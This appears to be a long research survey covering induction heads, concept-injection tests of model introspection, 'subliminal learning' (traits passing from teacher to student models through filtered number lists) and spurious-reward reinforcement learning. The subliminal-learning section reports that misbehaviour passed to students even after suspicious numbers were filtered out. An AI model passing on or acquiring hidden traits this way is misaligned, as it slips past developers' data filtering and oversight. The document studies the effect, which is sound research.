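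In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) scored every head in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion weights, on both properties. They then removed 1% to 20% of the heads by replacing each one's output with its average, and compared the damage with that from removing random heads. They mainly measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. To avoid circularity, they used other tasks to find the function-vector heads.

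In seven models, the top 2% of heads on the two lists had no heads in common, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores were correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Anyone who removes the top 10% of heads by induction score will therefore also remove many function-vector heads, and may blame the damage on the loss of induction.

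This seems to have happened in earlier work. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. But when they spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion weights lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy a lot. The two kinds of heads mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

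The result was different for the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, the gap between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads reduced this gap by more than removing function-vector heads did, though the contrast shrank in larger models. So the 2025 study overturned a common reading of the 2022 measurements, that induction heads are the main reason models can learn a task from examples, but it did not overturn the measurements themselves.

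*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split in an ordinary model and two variants, one that gains layers during training and one that reuses its layers. The damage from removing induction heads kept growing later in the text, but the damage from removing function-vector heads largely levelled off. This makes sense because a longer text contains more earlier patterns to continue, while a few examples may be enough to identify a task.

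Ablating heads in a finished model can't show whether induction heads helped to build the mechanism that replaced them. In the Pythia models, induction heads emerged at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many of the later function-vector heads started out with high induction scores, but no induction head started out as a function-vector head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps models develop function-vector heads. They propose testing this by removing induction heads during training, which would be a much better test than the timing alone.

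### Training models to copy

If induction heads drive in-context learning, then training that encourages them should improve it. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models of three sizes, some on natural text alone and others on natural text mixed with short random sequences that repeated themselves. The share of these sequences started at 50% and fell steadily to zero. All models of a given size used the same amount of computation.

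At the two smaller sizes, the exercises made induction heads appear in earlier layers, but scores did not consistently improve on standard benchmarks or on tasks like those that define function vectors. Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. The table gives the relative change in score on the function-style tasks after this removal and after removing the same number of random heads.

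| Model size (weights) | Natural text, induction heads removed | Natural text, random heads removed | Copying added, induction heads removed | Copying added, random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

They conclude that a mechanism can be present without being "load-bearing", and that models trained only on natural text relied more on their induction heads. The distinction is useful, but the numbers only partly support the second conclusion. At 0.5 billion weights, removing induction heads reduced the natural-text model's performance by about 10 points more than removing random heads did, but the difference was about 14 points for the copying model. The smallest natural-text model improved by 17% when it lost random heads, which suggests that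 the measurements are very noisy.

The results for the largest models also don't separate the presence of induction heads from their usefulness. At that size, the natural-text model had stronger early induction heads and did better on the function-style tasks. The other models were also trained on less natural text, because copying exercises replaced some of it.

### What remains of the induction claim

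Induction heads do continue repeated patterns, and models depend on them to do so. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance on artificial token sequences, whereas removing the same number of other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse after its induction heads were removed but stayed above chance, so it must have had some other way of predicting the sequences.

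Even copying doesn't depend on induction heads alone. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested eight small models and found that removing the MLP in the same layer as the top induction head reduced copying about as much as removing the head, or more. In the smallest Pythia model, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. Removing a whole MLP is a cruder intervention than removing one head, so some of the drop may come from general damage to the model.

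The claim that induction heads produce the *majority* of in-context learning therefore holds for small attention-only models and the 2022 measure. For learning a task from examples, it is wrong in the larger models that Yin and Steinhardt tested. They found that the relative contribution of induction heads changed with model size, and their largest models had 7 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading models. Extrapolating from their results would therefore repeat the mistake made in 2022 with small models.

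### Injecting a concept

In the work on introspection, researchers first changed the activations and later looked for the components responsible. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first appeared in 2025), Lindsey asked whether language models can report on their own activations. Asking a model what it is thinking can't settle this, because the model can imitate the many descriptions of thoughts in its training text. Lindsey therefore changed the activations so that he knew what a correct report would be.

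To represent a concept such as bread, he recorded the activations for "Tell me about bread" just before the reply and subtracted the average for other words. The difference is a vector, *v*. He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it and asked whether it detected one. In some trials he replaced the activations *h* at one layer with

*h* + α*v*,

where α sets the strength. The prompt was the same whether he injected anything or not.

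At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before it mentioned the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words. In one failed trial, the model denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and then changed its answer.

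Without an injection, Anthropic's publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials. If the actual false-alarm rate were 3%, that result would occur about one time in twenty, so the rate may not be zero, but it is well below 20%.

Lindsey did not claim to know how the detection worked, and wrote that the mechanism could be "rather shallow and narrowly specialized". He also tried random vectors, which led to a report in only 9 of 100 trials, even at a strength comparable to a concept vector with α = 8, four times the usual setting. But as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out, two vectors of equal length can do very different amounts of damage to a model's computation, so this result does not by itself show that the meaning of the vector matters.

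### A general push towards "yes"

To check whether an injection just makes a model more likely to say "yes" to anything, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was "no". Opus 4.1 did not say "yes" more often.

That control is weaker than it looks because it can miss a general shift toward "yes." Suppose an injection multiplies the odds of "yes" by 25 for every question. If the model would otherwise say "yes" to the injection question 1% of the time, the rate rises to about 20%. If it would say "yes" to an absurd question one time in a million, the rate rises to about 25 in a million, which is too small a change to notice. A proper comparison has to use the odds, which researchers can read directly from an open model.

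In small models, this comparison supports the sceptics. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B, a general shift towards "yes" explained the whole effect. The paper adds that the result may not apply to much larger models such as Claude Opus 4.

A general push toward answering "yes" cannot explain the results in some larger models. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during only the first part of a conversation, then stopped and asked the model about them. With a plain prompt, injection barely changed the probability of "yes", from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model might detect such a change, injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

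That is an 82-fold increase in the odds, enough to take a question from 50% to about 99%. But questions with no clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, moved by at most 8 percentage points. Questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 26 points, so injections may also interfere with how the model handles uncertainty.

The effect also depended heavily on the wording. The best result, 84% accuracy, came from a vague question after a page of meaningless filler text. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%.

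In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) ran the largest repetition, using 821 concepts and two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4–54% of its usable answers and Llama in 4–32%. Neither model falsely reported an injection in its 30 or 50 control trials. On ordinary questions with the answer "no", injections lowered the odds of "yes".

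They also tried questions closer to the original. At many layers, Qwen with an injection was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself, which suggests a bias specific to this kind of question. At one of the better layers, its output claimed a feeling of having hands in 29% of trials and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The rate for the real question was higher than for any of these, so some of the effect remains, but the detection rate alone overstates it.

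### Detecting that something is odd

Even a model that really responds to the injection may be detecting only that something is unusual. When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" in 75% of 4,733 cases. If it had partial access to the concept, its wrong guesses should be related to the right answer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly without identifying it. When a model names the concept correctly, the name may come from the injection itself, because a vector for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread" whatever the question.

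Pearson-Vogel and colleagues recovered the concept after the injection had stopped. With the best prompt, their model's choice among nine concepts gave 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information, which is like narrowing nine options to about three. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injection could have made the right option more likely without any recognition.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object to the design of the original test. If every trial is either normal or injected, "somebody changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in the same trials, so accuracy can't distinguish them. They added trials in which nobody touched the activations but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often called these trials injections too. When they let the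 models choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and nothing, neither model could reliably tell the first two apart.

This is good evidence that these models don't recognise an injection as such. Whether it counts against introspection depends on how introspection is defined. Singh and colleagues want evidence that a model represents its own states as states, and they note that a model could pass Lindsey's test without doing this, by following a rule such as "report tampering if the activations are unusually large". But they also accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing what had altered them. They could not run their test on the Claude models, whose weights are not public.

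### Tracing the detection

The behavioural tests left the mechanism unknown. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for it in Google's open model Gemma3-27B. They first ablated each layer's attention heads and MLP in turn. Removing any one layer's attention heads had little effect. Replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP with its average from runs without an injection reduced detection from 39% to 24%, the largest drop for any component.

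They then used transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but imitate an MLP's computation, to divide the MLPs' work into features. They picked 200 features that push the answer towards "no" and called them gates. The gates are active without an injection, and an injection turns them down. When the team restored the gates to their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the turned-down values into runs without an injection, the model reported an injection up to 25% of the time.

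Part of this result was to be expected, because the team had chosen the gates for favouring "no", so turning them back up was likely to produce more "no" answers. The more informative result is that an injection turns the gates down through the combined effect of hundreds of thousands of features in earlier layers, each of which responds to changes in particular directions. When the team ablated these "evidence carriers", the main gate's activity roughly doubled, while ablating control features left it about the same.

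This arrangement is hard to explain if the injected vector simply pushes the model towards answering "yes". The opposite vector should then push it towards "no". But for 23% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported an injection both when the team injected the difference between the two concepts and when they injected its opposite. Ablating the 200 features that most favour "yes" also had no meaningful effect on detection.

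The mechanism looks much more like a general anomaly detector, as Singh and colleagues had suspected. It also explains why models can detect an injection and still name the wrong concept. When the team made the model name a concept regardless, setting the gates back to normal reduced its success only from 58% to 46%, so naming must rely largely on other components.

The ability to detect injections depended heavily on training. Before its later training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, a model whose training stages are all public, the ability appeared only when the developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The team then removed the direction in Gemma's activations responsible for refusing requests. At a lower injection strength, detection rose from 11% to 64%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7%. Training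 a model to refuse requests may therefore also train it to deny that it has detected anything.

### Asking where instead of whether

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues designed a task that avoids several of these problems. They injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens, or nowhere, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". A general push towards "yes" can't help a model choose between ten positions. They also read the answer from the model's output probabilities, whereas most of the earlier studies used a second language model to judge a written reply.

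Three models with 4 to 12 billion weights named the right position in 44–66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for random guessing. The team tested each model only on the 300 concepts it located best, so the figures would be lower for concepts in general. False alarms were much more common than in Lindsey's experiment. With one shuffled set of labels, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "none" in only 13% of the trials without an injection.

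Using activation patching, the team found 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers that affect whether the model names a position at all, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer that help select which position it names. In one experiment, they took the gate heads' outputs from a run with the injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from a run with the injection at another. The models named the position from the router heads' run in 38–40% of trials and the position from the gate heads' run in 3–5%.

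Macar and colleagues found almost no role for attention heads, but the tasks differ. In Lindsey's design, the injection continues through the reply, so the change is already present where the model answers. In the newer task, attention heads have to carry the information there from an earlier token. The two studies probably describe different routes to a report, and neither covers everything people call introspection.

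### An untested mechanism and an unknown one

Researchers agreed in 2022 that language models learn from their prompts, but they were unsure which parts of the models were responsible. Olsson and colleagues proposed induction heads, a specific kind of attention head, which made their claim easy to test. Researchers didn't test it in larger models until three years later, when they attributed learning from examples to other heads. The delay mattered because many researchers had come to treat induction heads as the established explanation.

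In the introspection experiments, the effect itself was in doubt. If adding a vector changes a model's answer, the vector caused the change, but it may have pushed the model toward that answer without the model detecting anything. Benveniste's effect was also in doubt, and it disappeared when outsiders held the codes identifying the samples. The concept injection effect has replicated better. Several groups found it in models they chose themselves, with few or no false alarms in the larger models. They could then examine the models' internals, where they found a simpler process than "introspective awareness" suggests.

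All of these experiments put models in a situation that never arises in normal use. Lindsey warned that it was unclear how his results would carry over to natural conditions, and Zou and colleagues left for later work the question of whether their gate heads contribute to unprompted reports. A model's ability to report an injected vector is therefore weak evidence that its ordinary statements about its own reasoning are accurate.

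## A real effect whose carrier was missing: subliminal learning

In July 2025, a group of AI researchers reported an effect that sounds much like high dilution. They had a language model that favoured owls write lists of numbers. They then removed everything except the numbers and trained a second model on them, and the second model began to favour owls too. They called this subliminal learning, but nobody could identify what in the numbers carried the preference.

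### The owl experiment

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a language model that it loved owls, using a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the conversation). They asked this "teacher" to continue lists of numbers and kept only replies in a strict format, such as "(285, 574, 384, …)". They then fine-tuned (further trained) a fresh copy of the original model on these replies. This "student" never saw the instruction about owls.

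With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). For students whose teacher had no favourite, the figure was 12%. The second group serves as a control, because fine-tuning on any lists of numbers could change how a model talks about animals. The two groups differed only in the teacher's system prompt.

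The team got similar results when the teacher wrote computer code or worked through mathematics problems. When the team trained a teacher to misbehave, its students also gave harmful answers, even after the team had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

*Nature* published the work in April 2026. According to its press release, the mechanism was unclear and needed further study. In June, the page title of an article by Hughes (2026), *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, still contained the claim that scientists "can't figure out why" the effect happens.

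### Early reasons to believe it

The best early evidence was that the effect depended on the student's base model. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed students based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. If references to owls had slipped through the filter, a Qwen student should have picked them up as well. The one exception was that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, and Cloud and colleagues think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same saved set of weights. The published version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), therefore says that the effect needs "the same (or behaviourally matched) base models".

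The team also looked for the trait in the numbers by asking language models to classify the lists, giving models many lists as examples in a prompt, and reading many lists themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed it. The team released their code, and a reader who commented on the online post of *Subliminal Learning* soon reproduced the owl result. In the same discussion, the authors said they had failed to transmit "wealth seeking behavior".

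The reader also noticed that, when asked for its *least* favourite animal, the student answered "owl" more often than the original model did, in about 1% of answers compared with almost none. So the student might have acquired a preference for owls, or only a tendency to write the word.

### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about when this kind of transfer should happen. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights. The teacher takes one small training step that reduces some loss *L*, for instance its error on the sentence "My favourite animal is the owl". The student then takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. To a first approximation, the student's step cannot increase *L*, and it will reduce *L* unless the two weight changes are at right angles.

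The reasoning is short. Let *J* be the table of numbers that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. For a small step, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student's training reduces the squared difference, its weights change by

Δₛ = η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ,

where η is the size of the step and *J*ᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, which turns a desired change in the outputs back into changes in the weights. The overlap between the two steps is

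Δ · Δₛ = η|*J*Δ|².

A squared length can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, sideways. Since the teacher's step went downhill on *L*, the student's does too. The inputs affect *J* but not the sign of the result, so they don't need to have anything to do with owls. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive the same kind of square in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* by tracking the student's predictions instead of its weights.

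A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, illustrates the effect. Both weights start at 0. The model's preference for owls is *a*, and its output on number tasks is *a* + *b*. Training the teacher on owls raises *a* to 0.1, which also raises its number output to 0.1. The student is then trained to match that output, and gradient descent raises both of its weights equally, to 0.05. The student now has half the teacher's preference for owls, though nobody trained it on owls. If the student were a different model, with number output *b* − *a*, it would reach 0.1 by raising *b* to 0.05 and lowering *a* to −0.05, which would reduce its preference for owls.

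A commenter on the post objected that the theorem guarantees very little, because a student's step at right angles to the teacher's also satisfies it. Someone could accept the theorem and still expect number training to have no effect on the student's preference for owls. One author largely agreed, writing that "armed only with the theorem, I would not have predicted our results". The theorem also assumes a single step, unfiltered data, and a student that sees the teacher's exact outputs. In the owl experiment, the student took many steps on filtered data and saw only the numbers that the teacher happened to write.

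The theorem showed that established theory allows and even favours such transfer, which nobody has shown for water memory. It did not explain the size of the effect or identify the carrier.

### From one step to many

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the reasoning holds over a whole training run. They used a small handwritten-digit classifier from the original paper, which has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. Starting from the same random weights as the teacher, the student learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

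At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction the student moved with the direction that would have improved its digit recognition. The two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but the overlap was positive in 78% of steps. When the researchers removed the overlapping component from every step where it was positive, accuracy fell to 10%. The student still learned to match the spare outputs just as well, so removing it did no visible general damage. This is very good evidence that the overlap caused the improvement in digit recognition in this small network.

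The theorem concerns small steps, so transfer should weaken if the teacher moves far from the common starting point. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, found this pattern in both ordinary small networks and quantum ones. As the teacher moved further away, the student's accuracy first rose, because there was more to learn, and then fell.

### Entangled tokens and divergence tokens

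For language models, researchers still had to find out which features of the number lists transmitted the preference. In 2025, Zur and colleagues proposed that some tokens are entangled. A language model computes scores for tens of thousands of tokens from a few thousand activations, so it cannot adjust every score independently. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) explains that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087". Putting "087" in a prompt can also make a model favour owls. A teacher that favours owls would then write "087" slightly more often than usual, and a student that learned to do the same would start to favour owls.

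Schrodi and colleagues tested this by excluding the entangled tokens from the student's training, and the student still acquired the trait. They traced most of the effect to "divergence tokens", the rare places in a list where teachers with different favourites would predict different next tokens. After "412, 5", for example, a teacher that favours owls might continue with a 3 and one that favours cats with a 7. When Schrodi and colleagues left these tokens out of the training, the transfer mostly disappeared.

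That ruled out entanglement as a necessary cause and showed where most of the signal was. But the location was unsurprising, since a place where all teachers write the same digit gives the student little information about which of them wrote the list. The finding also doesn't explain how a 3 in place of a 7 leads the student to prefer owls.

### A vector that passes from teacher to student

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) proposed an answer. Steering vectors, like the concept vectors in the introspection experiments, change a model's behaviour when researchers add them to its activations. Blank and colleagues measured how the prompt about loving an animal shifted the teacher's activations on average, and how training shifted the student's. The two shifts pointed in similar directions. The researchers then intervened on both shifts.

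| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Add the teacher's vector to the original model while it writes numbers, with no prompt about the animal | Its students acquire the trait |
| Remove the vector from a prompted teacher while it writes numbers | Its students acquire almost none of the trait |
| Add the student's vector to the original model | The original model favours the animal |
| Reset the trained student's activations along its vector to their original values | More than half of the trait disappears |

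On this account, the vector makes the teacher talk about owls and also nudges its choice of numbers in arbitrary ways that depend on the details of that model. The filter removes the talk of owls but leaves the nudged numbers. A student with the same internal wiring can best imitate those numbers by acquiring the vector, and the liking for owls comes with it. In a model with different wiring, the same vector wouldn't produce those numbers.

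The account also predicts which traits will pass from teacher to student. The team tried 16 animals in Qwen. For four of them (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the teacher's vector directly never made the model name the animal, and students didn't acquire the preference. Across all 16, the correlation between the effect of adding the vector and the students' preference was 0.75.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, support one half of this account and dispute the other. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Meta's Llama, whereas noise should have weakened it if it relied on learned associations, such as cats having nine lives. This suggests that arbitrary quirks shared by teacher and student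 carry the trait.

However, Hadley and Gultepe found a steering vector in the student only when they had used one to create the teacher. Students of prompted teachers acquired the trait just as well without a matching vector. The choice of vector may explain part of the disagreement, since Hadley and Gultepe derived theirs from the request "Tell me about cats" and Blank and colleagues used the effect of the prompt itself. But Hadley and Gultepe also failed when they tried to train a steering vector directly on a prompted teacher's numbers. The vector account probably describes some models and teachers much better than others.

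A single vector can't carry everything that can pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random network, a function that no language model could already know. The student saw only the teacher's word lists and answers to everyday questions, which contained no digits or words related to the task. The student's predictions accounted for 38% of the variation in the function's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's and 27% for the best straight-line formula. The team then optimised a steering vector for the same task. It matched the student on familiar inputs, at 39%, but on inputs outside the training range it accounted for only 11% of the variation, compared with 29% for the student.

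This result required training the student on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens. When trained only on the words the teacher had written, the student learned the answer format and nothing else. Some of the team's other results did not need the probabilities. Training on a teacher's ordinary written answers raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27% to 60%. A student can also partly pick up a conditional habit. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number lists answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names.

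### How easily the effect disappears

Most studies of open models use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The rank sets how complex that correction can be. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer in Qwen was strongest at a middle rank that differed between animals, and vanished when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer with full training, or with the plain gradient descent that the theorem describes. A shared starting point should still push the model in the right direction in these cases, so either the push is too small to notice or something else cancels it.

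The system prompt mattered just as much. The original Qwen model named the wolf as its favourite animal 9% of the time. A student trained and tested with Qwen's default prompt did so 50% of the time, but only 13% with an empty prompt. Another student, trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, named the wolf 98% of the time with that prompt and about 1% with Qwen's. Nief and colleagues removed most of the effect by switching off the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the default prompt.

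"Artifact" in their title refers to the claim that the effect occurs only under particular training conditions, not to a measurement error. The student's answers do change, and the number lists cause the change. Whether the claim is right matters for judging the effect's practical importance, but the effect is real either way.

In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), an independent team in Zurich, confirmed the central claim but found large differences between models. The effect was strong in some students based on Qwen. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred Donald Trump, one named him in 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen students of teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the controls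 did. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral.

Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1, but when Hadley and Gultepe tested the same model, their student models named the target animal almost every time. Their different training settings seem the most likely reason. Nobody can now repeat the main GPT-4.1 experiment exactly, because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning of that model and never disclosed how its fine-tuning worked.

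### What reaches the student

By autumn 2026, researchers were asking how precisely a trait passes from teacher to student. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on one teacher's data changed the probability of 30 possible answers. Data from a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 such tests, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite, and in 508 a closely related answer did. A study that measures only the teacher's favourite can therefore miss much of what the student learned.

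Amjith and colleagues looked for the trait in images. They trained students on number lists using a Qwen model that processes text and pictures. In 53 of 56 students, the activations for unrelated pictures moved towards those for pictures of the trait. For animals and colours, the average shift was about 5% of the distance. When an image generator used a cat student to read its prompts, it drew cats more often. For the prompt "My favorite cute creature", the increase was 8.9 percentage points. Favourite colours and art styles hardly appeared in the pictures.

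They also trained students of teachers that hated cats. These students named the cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of cat lovers (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). For the colour crimson, the teacher's attitude did make a difference. Students of a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favourite in 65% of answers, compared with 3% for students of one that hated it. The reader who doubted that the owl student really liked owls therefore had a point, because students often pick up the teacher's topic but only sometimes its attitude.

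A student can pick up a teacher's preference without reading anything the teacher wrote. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had students write lists of numbers or invented syllables, had a judge model with a favourite animal score them, and trained the students by rewarding the better-scoring lists. The student picked up the judge's preference in 17 of 48 combinations of model, method and animals, though the shifts were small. In the number lists, Kim and Choi identified the carrier as the size of the numbers, because mentioning a given animal in the judge's prompt made the judge favour larger or smaller numbers. When they removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges with different favourites, the transfer stopped.

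### Filtering and dilution

Cloud and colleagues removed every reference to owls and still got an effect, much as Benveniste's laboratory reported one after diluting the antibody until none was left. But unlike dilution, which removed the antibody itself, a filter that discards badly formatted replies doesn't change the relative probabilities of the replies it keeps. If the teacher was 10% more likely to write one list of numbers than another, and both lists pass the filter, the first is still 10% more likely among the replies that remain.

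Small differences in probability add up. Suppose an owl teacher writes a 7 at a certain place in 11% of its lists, and an ordinary model in 10%. A single list reveals almost nothing. In 10,000 lists, the owl teacher would write about 1,100 sevens there and the ordinary model about 1,000, a difference of more than three standard deviations at just one place. This is why people can read the lists without noticing anything. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a probe to tell a panda teacher's lists from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where guessing gives 0.50. They concluded that the two kinds could not be meaningfully separated. That is fair for a single list, but a student learns from thousands. Collecting more water at a dilution of 10¹²⁰ does not help in the same way.

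In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) showed how much information about a teacher's trait remains after filtering. They used a known steering vector as the trait and trained students to recover it. Students trained on the teacher's full next-token probabilities recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred number lists, while those trained only on the numbers the teacher had written matched it much less closely, even with tens of thousands of lists. The filtered data still contained the trait, and the large datasets served mainly to average out sampling randomness.

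A filter can itself add information to training data. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used uniformly random numbers and no teacher. They estimated how each number would affect a model's favourite animal, and changed that favourite by leaving selected numbers out of training. They don't yet know why this works, and the effective numbers vary between models. The filter in the owl experiment checked only format, so it could not have selected numbers this way.

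Researchers can also isolate what the student received. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) had one teacher write data for several unrelated tasks and trained a separate student on each set. They then looked for the change in weights that all the students shared. When they amplified this change, the model began mentioning the teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions, so they could identify the trait without knowing it beforehand. Nobody has isolated and amplified the supposed pattern in a high dilution in this way.

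Both effects are fragile, but they fail under different conditions. Benveniste's effect failed when an outsider held the blinding code, which should not affect the water. Subliminal learning fails with another base model, rank or system prompt. These are all part of the physical set-up, and any other laboratory can copy them. A program can count how often a student model outputs "owl", so a hopeful experimenter has no ambiguous cells to judge, as there were in Benveniste's experiments. The experimenter can still choose which animals, models and settings to report, and because the effect is so uneven, those choices can make it look much more general than it is.

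## Gains from random rewards: one result with three rival explanations

In the owl experiment, the lists of numbers carried information about the teacher, although nobody could see it. In June 2025, another group reported that a language model became much better at mathematics after training that rewarded its answers by coin flip. A coin flip carries no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from somewhere else.

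### How rewards train a model

Developers often train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the program gives each right answer a 1 and each wrong one a 0. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely. In a popular algorithm called GRPO, the strength of the push on answer *i* is

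*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*),

where *r* is the reward and the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers to that problem. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer gets a push of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

Checkers make mistakes. If a checker rewards a share ρ⁺ of the wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of the right ones, the useful signal shrinks by a factor of

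*J* = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻,

as Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, explain in a survey of 58 studies. A coin flip makes both kinds of mistake half the time, so *J* is 0. The model's weights should then drift without learning anything.

### Coin flips for Qwen

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised for mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

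| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues wrote in an online summary, "Our findings shocked us." Chance variation on a 500-question test can't explain a 21-point gain, and runs with other reward probabilities gained 15 to 20 points.

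The same paper reported two reasons for caution. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. On AIME 2025, a competition whose questions appeared after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

### A starting score that was too low

Some of the gain may come from baseline scores that were too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared seven papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, with official and standardised test results, and found that most had under-reported the models' scores before training. A model can lose points because it puts its answer in the wrong format or runs out of space. If training fixes that, the score rises even though the model is no better at mathematics.

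*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports direct evidence of this. The untrained Qwen model scored much lower with the usual chat template, a fixed wrapper of text around each question. Training mostly returned the model to the score it could already reach without the template. Shao and colleagues themselves found that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt could substantially raise the untrained model's score.

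The Clamart laboratory had a similar problem with its control counts. But a low baseline doesn't explain why random rewards would correct the format, or why they did so for Qwen but not for Llama.

### Clipping and the habit of writing code

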